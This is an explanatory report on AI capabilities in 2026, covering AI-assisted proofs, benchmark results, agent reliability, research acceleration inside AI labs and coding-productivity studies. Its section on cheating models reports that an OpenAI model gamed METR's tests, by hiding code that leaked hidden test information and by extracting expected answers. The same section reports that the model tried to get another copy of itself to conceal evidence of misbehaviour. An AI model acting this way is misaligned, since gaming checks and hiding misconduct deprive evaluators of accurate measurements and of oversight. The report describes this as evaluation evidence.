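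Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

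This proof is the best single case for superhuman innovation. The problem had resisted excellent mathematicians since 1859, and Alpöge, who had the winning plan, says that the machine overtook him. But nobody understands the proof yet, so nobody can say whether it contains a profound new idea or an enormous calculation that his plan made possible. One team has reportedly cut it to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If so, more than 99 percent of the original was unnecessary, and people may find out fairly soon which of the two it contains.

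### How often does AI succeed?

Announcements of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed. In the summer, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

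Epoch AI reports failures as well as successes on its FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a fixed budget. That is only 3 percent, but no person had solved any of these problems, and the model might have solved more with a larger budget. The result is still hard to reconcile with the most optimistic forecasts. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, quoted by METR, predicted in August that about 99 percent of current mathematical questions would have answers by the end of 2026.

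The same model, GPT-6 Astra, does far better on problems whose answers somebody already knows. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark, and the best AI score on it was about 5 percent in July 2025. Only 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

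ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to adaptability. It puts an AI in small interactive environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

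The higher score is relevant to real work because a company that uses AI will also give it the best software available, although some people would dismiss the score as an artefact. The 37-point gap suggests that the model could already do much of what the test requires but was failing to retain what it had learned. Neither score shows superhuman innovation, because ordinary people can do the whole test.

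### Why mathematics moved first

Companies can train AI on mathematics without paying an expert to mark every answer, because software can score the answers for reinforcement learning. TechSpot makes the same point about code, which a computer can test by running it. Creative work and ethical questions have no comparable test.

Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt. Across 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent, and checking the attempts in Lean will identify it. The model can therefore be useful even though 99.9 percent of its attempts fail. A chemist with 3,000 suggested molecules and the same odds would have to make and test them to find one that works.

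A case in biology shows what can happen without such a checker. On 23 September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed much less than Anthropic implied.

Lean would not have prevented that argument, because it checks whether a theorem is true, not who thought of it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Evidence of superhuman innovation has to show that the idea was new as well as correct, and novelty gets harder to show as more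 researchers discuss unpublished work with AI.

### Has the pace of discovery risen?

One way around arguments over credit is to count discoveries, whoever made them. METR collected public records in several fields and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit:

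| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

In the records, AI is credited with 15 of the 36 cURL findings but only about 1 percent of Microsoft's. The number of important discoveries also may not grow as fast as the total. The security firm VulnCheck found that known vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while those that attackers had exploited rose 10 percent. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

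In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers on the research site arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. But the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that arXiv papers did not seem to contain more theorems or other results than before. METR also checked old lists of famous open problems and found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, which it called weak evidence. METR published its findings in August, before the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann results, so its conclusion about mathematics is probably too cautious now.

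METR's third finding was no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, which is less favorable to AI enthusiasts. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a speed-up.

This also suggests that automatic checking alone doesn't explain AI's recent results. A computer can score a chess program by playing 20,000 games and time an algorithm to a fraction of a second. If automatic checking were enough, AI should have been breaking records in these areas too. METR calls the result somewhat of a puzzle and suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit language models better than others, or that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The difference between these areas and those where AI has done well matters for recursive self-improvement,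 because AI research may be more like tuning an algorithm than proving a theorem.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

Robin Hanson, an economist who has followed AI since 1984, argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that skill in mathematics may not carry over very far to other fields. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well, which he says could be because they have a few general methods that make everything easier to learn, or because they have better brain hardware that lets them apply a large inherited set of specific skills faster and more reliably. Hanson favors the second explanation. In that case, an AI that has mastered mathematics would still have to learn most other jobs separately, and even runaway progress in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

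Hanson's economic evidence for this is that AI has not gained much traction in most other jobs and that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen. Two of his readers replied that it is too early to look. One wrote that companies have not yet been through a yearly round of reviews and hiring plans since coding agents became useful. The other pointed out that colleagues have to understand and trust an AI's changes before accepting them, however good the changes are. These replies weaken Hanson's evidence but don't refute his theory, because slow employers would delay AI's effects whether or not its skills are general. Hanson also says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, which doesn't fit the rise that Todd recorded up to July.

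People who think that general methods transfer can cite the range of mathematical results from OpenAI's models, which cover fluids, number theory, quantum fields and the limits of computation. Very few mathematicians could contribute to all four. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because its environments are meant to be unfamiliar. Hanson could answer that software scores all of these, so they show transfer only among tasks that software can check.

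Essays are an awkward case for both sides. Hanson agrees that AI writes them very well, although no software can mark an essay as reliably as Lean checks a proof. He attributes this to the vast amount of human writing that language models learned from. On that account, AI would do well wherever it has either plentiful examples or automatic checks, and the most informative tests would be jobs with neither, such as running a building project. A laboratory could also test Hanson's theory by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone, then teaching contract law to both copies. If the copy with extra mathematics training needed nearly as many examples as the other, Hanson would be right.

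Even if intelligence is general, Chollet may be right that it has diminishing returns. The results in mathematics seem to count against him, since problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades should not be solved in days if those mathematicians were already near the point where more intelligence adds little.

Chollet could reply that the agents succeeded because there were so many of them. If all 10,000 worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they spent 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Witten's remark about ten Balabans suggests the same. But OpenAI's Euler proof took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, which a university could easily have paid for. An agent may, however, do far more thinking in an hour than a person does.

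Smith answers that data centres can run many minds even if each mind's ability is limited, which fits the Navier–Stokes result well. His answer fits less well in fields where chance limits how well anyone can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it does in predicting elections. Chance can make an excellent election forecast wrong but doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so extra intelligence may be unusually useful in mathematics.

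## What do current AI systems still fail to do in real work?

The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 could fail thousands of times, as long as a proof checker identified the one attempt that worked. Most paid work has no such checker, so a person has to notice when an AI agent misreads a contract or starts the wrong experiment. This makes reliability the main limit on AI at work. Current agents can do many kinds of tasks some of the time, but there are few long tasks they can complete nearly every time.

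### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The agent will get the whole job right about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If it made half as many mistakes (97.5 percent accuracy per step), it would succeed 60 percent of the time, and with 99 percent accuracy it would succeed 82 percent of the time. Improvement can therefore look sudden, because a change that a user would hardly notice in a single step can greatly raise the success rate for the whole job.

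The calculation underestimates agents that notice and fix their own mistakes, since an agent that repairs half of its errors does as well as one that makes half as many. But an uncaught error can also ruin other work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October mathematics manuscripts one day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

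Time horizons show the same weakness. METR's tracker gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts its 80 percent horizon at only about 4 hours. A customer who can accept only one failure in five can therefore give it tasks at most about a quarter as long as a customer who can accept one in two.

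METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates as tasks get longer, and two points are enough to draw such a curve. If the 50 percent horizon is exactly 16 hours, the odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Each doubling of the task's length therefore halves the odds, and the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

p = 16 / (16 + t).

| Success rate the customer needs | Longest suitable task |
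|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates well. They still show why a long 50 percent horizon is weak evidence that a model can do work where mistakes have serious consequences.

Compounding errors explain only part of the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 5.2 hours. The actual 80 percent horizon is shorter, which suggests that agents fail some short tasks because they are hard for reasons other than length.

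This limitation is shrinking fast on the kind of task METR uses. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. At that rate, a 4-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours in just over a year.

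### Cheating models and broken tests

In June, METR (2026) got three incompatible estimates when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

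| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Ignoring the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, and who should therefore doubt the scale.

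The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 4.3 months, AI would take more than a year and a half to improve that much, so a single scoring decision changes the estimate by as much as all that progress would. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

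The lowest figure is the most useful to an employer, since a program doesn't work if it passes its tests only because the agent found the answers. That figure may still be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat.

It will be hard to tell whether cheating is becoming less common. A later model caught cheating less often might cheat less, or might just hide it better. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried about future models if such faults became much rarer.

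Bad tests can also make AI look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies long used to compare coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore have scored as low as 84 percent on the full set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

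### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Records of real work avoid some of these problems but have others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

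In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the intervention figures only because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, so the system does not do these tasks on its own.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own:

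| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed at most of these tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and, according to ixbt.com, at 72 percent of technical questions. They succeeded at only 35 percent of attempts to launch a training run, 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research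 infrastructure.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement in its agents' success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The rate rises without any progress in AI if researchers learn which jobs agents do well, and it understates progress if they give better agents harder jobs. OpenAI's data can't separate the two effects, but rerunning a fixed set of old tasks with each new model could.

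Researchers value these agents highly despite their unreliability. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Infobae reports that in another small OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These choices are hypothetical, but an unreliable agent can still save time if a person can spot its failures quickly. For example, an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time at a three-hour task saves an average of about 83 minutes, minus the time spent checking its work. The researcher saves about an hour if checking takes 20 minutes, but loses time if it takes an hour and a half.

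The time people spend checking AI work matters as much as the success rate. Some OpenAI researchers complain about this time and describe some of what agents produce as "AI slop" that needs close review. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of time to correct.

Google is more cautious about its own systems. The safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It reports that some parts of the research are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

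### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam converted the companies' data into time horizons and compared them with forecasts. In his analysis of 21 November, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Using the rule of thumb about Epoch AI's index, he estimates that METR's benchmark would show horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours for current models, or 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He finds that the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

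If Naam is right, forecasts that extrapolate from METR's chart start from a large overestimate of what AI can do today. But his comparison changes several factors at once.

One possible explanation for the gaps is the speed of the person used for comparison. METR times generally skilled programmers, but Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the particular code can be up to ten times faster. A job that METR would count as five hours might take an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3.3 and 4.1. Naam is right that a factor of ten doesn't fully explain a gap of 33, but it could explain most of it. How much it explains depends on whether OpenAI's classifier estimates the time an expert would take or the time an ordinary programmer would take. The classifier's description mentions only a human, without specifying which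 kind.

The tasks also differ. METR needs tasks that software can score, with clear instructions and everything the agent requires, while researchers give agents vague and sometimes impossible requests. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upward for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. However, he can only guess how many tasks were impossible, and small errors in that guess matter a lot when the success rate is close to the maximum possible.

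A mixture of tasks also makes any 80 percent horizon look short. An agent might, for example, succeed at 99 percent of monitoring jobs and 50 percent of coding jobs, however long they are. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 74.5 percent at every length. It therefore has no 80 percent horizon, even though researchers could safely leave it to monitor a training run all week. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that something similar is happening. If so, Naam's 16-minute figure describes the average request poorly and the best uses of AI even more poorly.

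The benchmark estimates are also shaky. The longest 80 percent horizon in METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The nine-hour figure comes from extending the rule of thumb to newer models. The 4-hour horizon is 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes, while the nine-hour figure is 33 times as long.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The two rows of success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. The middle of the first range, on a scale of doublings, is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the second is about 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 0.85 to 1 at the shorter length and 0.54 to 1 at the longer one, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. Following the same curve toward shorter tasks, the odds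 reach 4 to 1 after about 3.4 halvings, at around 16 minutes. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80 percent figures are sensitive to small changes in the results. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the estimate would have been 24 minutes. But the pattern supports half of Naam's case. The length of task that agents can do reliably seems to have barely increased, while the length they can do about half the time has more than doubled, which is not much slower than the benchmark trend. Naam's chart therefore supports the conclusion that AI is hardly improving at real research only if one looks at the stricter measure alone.

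Google has published data for only one period, so nobody can calculate a trend. Anthropic has released nothing comparable, and METR had to leave the most informative evidence out of its recent assessment of Anthropic. Naam calls this irresponsible.

Even a large gap might not delay AI for long. Naam himself points out that a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, AI would make up a factor of 33 in less than two years and a factor of 3.3 in about seven months. At the pace of the 80 percent row above, making up a factor of 33 would take nearly eight years. The forecasts depend much more on this difference in pace than on whether the current horizon is 16 minutes or an hour.

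### Freelance projects and office tasks

Software research is a favourable setting for AI because the people who assign the tasks also build the agents. The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The score is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

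When the benchmark first appeared, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the scores eight months later:

| System | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with Claude Cowork) | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Both sides can use these results. The best model failed to meet a professional standard on five projects out of six, but its score was more than six times the best score when the benchmark launched. If progress continued at the same speed along an S-shaped curve, AI would pass half the projects about seven months after the Fable 5 result and four-fifths after about a year. This projection deserves little confidence because it uses only two data points, especially since the remaining projects may require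 skills that improve more slowly, such as judging an animation by eye.

The index gives no partial credit. An architectural model with one misplaced staircase counts as a failure, even though an architect could fix it in ten minutes. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of how often AI could replace a freelancer, but not of how much it could help one.

Passing every project in the Remote Labor Index would not amount to automating freelance work either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index along with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and APEX-Agents. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can do a whole profession's work from start to finish. A benchmark usually gives the agent a finished brief,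 while a real designer has to find out what the client wants, often when the client doesn't know, and change the plan when the budget falls.

AI could get better at office work by suddenly mastering one narrow set of tasks after another, or by slowly improving at nearly all of them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested which pattern holds in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found little evidence of sudden jumps and concluded that improvement is mostly broad and continuous. This fits OpenAI's uneven success rates, because AI can be much better at some tasks than others while it improves at all of them. However, the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so its result doesn't apply to physical work such as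 plumbing or to the parts of office work that happen in meetings.

If they're right, few workers will see AI suddenly learn their whole job. But a gradual rise in ability can still cause a sudden change in use. A firm that needs 95 percent reliability gets almost no benefit as an agent improves from 60 to 90 percent, but may then hand over the work within a year.

### Deciding what is worth doing

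An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong experiment. OpenAI's researchers think that agents are worse than people at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote for them between January and August. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra and that models helped implement them.

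By November, researchers working on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra were an exception, saying they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety still attributed every idea they named to people. Interviews like these depend on memory and on how people assign credit, so they can't show how quickly the human advantage is shrinking. One of the researchers claims better judgement than the agents about which ideas deserve attention, but has no confidence that this advantage will last.

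## How much of a gain on a task becomes finished output?

An AI agent can save a programmer hours of typing without getting the program finished much sooner, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, combine it with everyone else's and release it. Software is the best field for seeing how much of a gain remains after these steps, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage.

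### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and AI does 3 hours' worth of it ten times faster. Those 3 hours shrink to 18 minutes while the other 7 stay the same, so the job now takes 7.3 hours and goes about 1.37 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share.

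| Share of the job AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Once AI does its share of a job ten times as fast, speeding it up further adds little to output unless that share is large. Expanding AI's share of the job would increase output far more.

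The law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which can make it too optimistic or too pessimistic. If someone has to spend 2.7 hours checking the AI's work in the example above, the gain disappears. But faster coding may lead people to reorganise the job or take on projects they would never have started otherwise.

### Trials with experienced programmers

METR's trial in early 2025 is the best-known evidence that AI can slow people down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI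 was allowed.

Screen recordings suggest why. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned that programmers might gain a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result. The trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old.

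A larger follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks began in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

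METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made the hours they reported for each task hard to interpret.

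Leaving a small number of tasks out of a trial can hide a real gain. If AI makes a fifth of someone's work ten times faster and has no effect on the rest, it cuts their total time by 18 percent. But if they withhold that fifth from the trial, the trial will show no effect.

A forum reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and programmers using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and found a speed-up of about 20 percent. This is some evidence against a huge gain that the trial missed, but the reanalysis has to guess at the missing work from the work programmers submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

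### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because nobody asks them to. Their weakness is instead that people choose when and how much to use AI.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but how much of the rise AI caused depends on the method:

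| Measure | April 2026, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer (the company's target) | 2.31 times |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Estimated effect of AI on a developer's own output | 1.72 times |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone that month | 1.46 times |

He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate was not statistically significant. These methods may understate AI's effect because they exclude the company's steep rise in output in early 2026, even if AI caused it.

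When managers set a target, employees may find ways to hit it without doing more work. Developers don't seem to have done this in the obvious way, by splitting one pull request into several, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The timing also suggests that the effect is real. Output barely changed when the order went out, but it rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use.

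The gain was 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. This difference may help explain METR's 2025 result, since the programmers in that study worked on mature projects. The company gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to released software

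A merged pull request is still some way from a product that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. These are the cumulative effects of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the programmer, then agents that work alone:

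| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The figure for pull requests is well above He and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect at their company, which was 1.46 times, so the size of the gain at that stage is uncertain. But in Demirer and colleagues' data, most of that gain disappears before release.

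Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. In other words, extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, for example, output is

(½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. As with Amdahl's law, the slow part sets a ceiling, and economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies.

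However, the number of releases probably understates the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month will still have 12 releases a year even if AI lets it put twice as many features into each one. Lines of code probably overstate the gain, because AI can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50. The true gain in useful software is probably between 1.3 and 2.5 times, but neither study measured it directly.

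The share of code that AI writes is even less informative about output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent. A company that announces that AI writes most of its new code, as Google has, may be producing far more software or nearly the same amount.

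### Where the gain goes

Much of the gain is lost in review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an automated AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, so the number with such comments rose only about 1.7 times, little more than the number of reviewers. AI checks or approvals without comments covered most of the rest.

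After review, the new code has to work with everyone else's. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that the success rate of builds (automated runs that assemble and test a program) has fallen to 70.8 percent, a five-year low. A lot of hasty AI code could explain the fall, but the figure alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Coordination between people takes time too. An agent may write a payment page in an hour, but the page can't go live until the legal, design and security teams agree on what it should do.

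There may also be no demand for the extra software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. User reviews did not rise to match either, according to MIT Sloan, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need longer to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations. We can infer little from this about the software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

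Lower-quality code could cancel part of the gain much later. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes the company had to undo stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But code can pass these tests and still be hard to modify two years later. Other research they cite is mixed. Some studies found that programmers rewrite agents' code more often, while one controlled experiment found that it was no harder to maintain.

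### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun shows how much of a gain on a task can become finished output when the later steps are also fast. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines while he supervised. He merged the result after 11 days, and the computing cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

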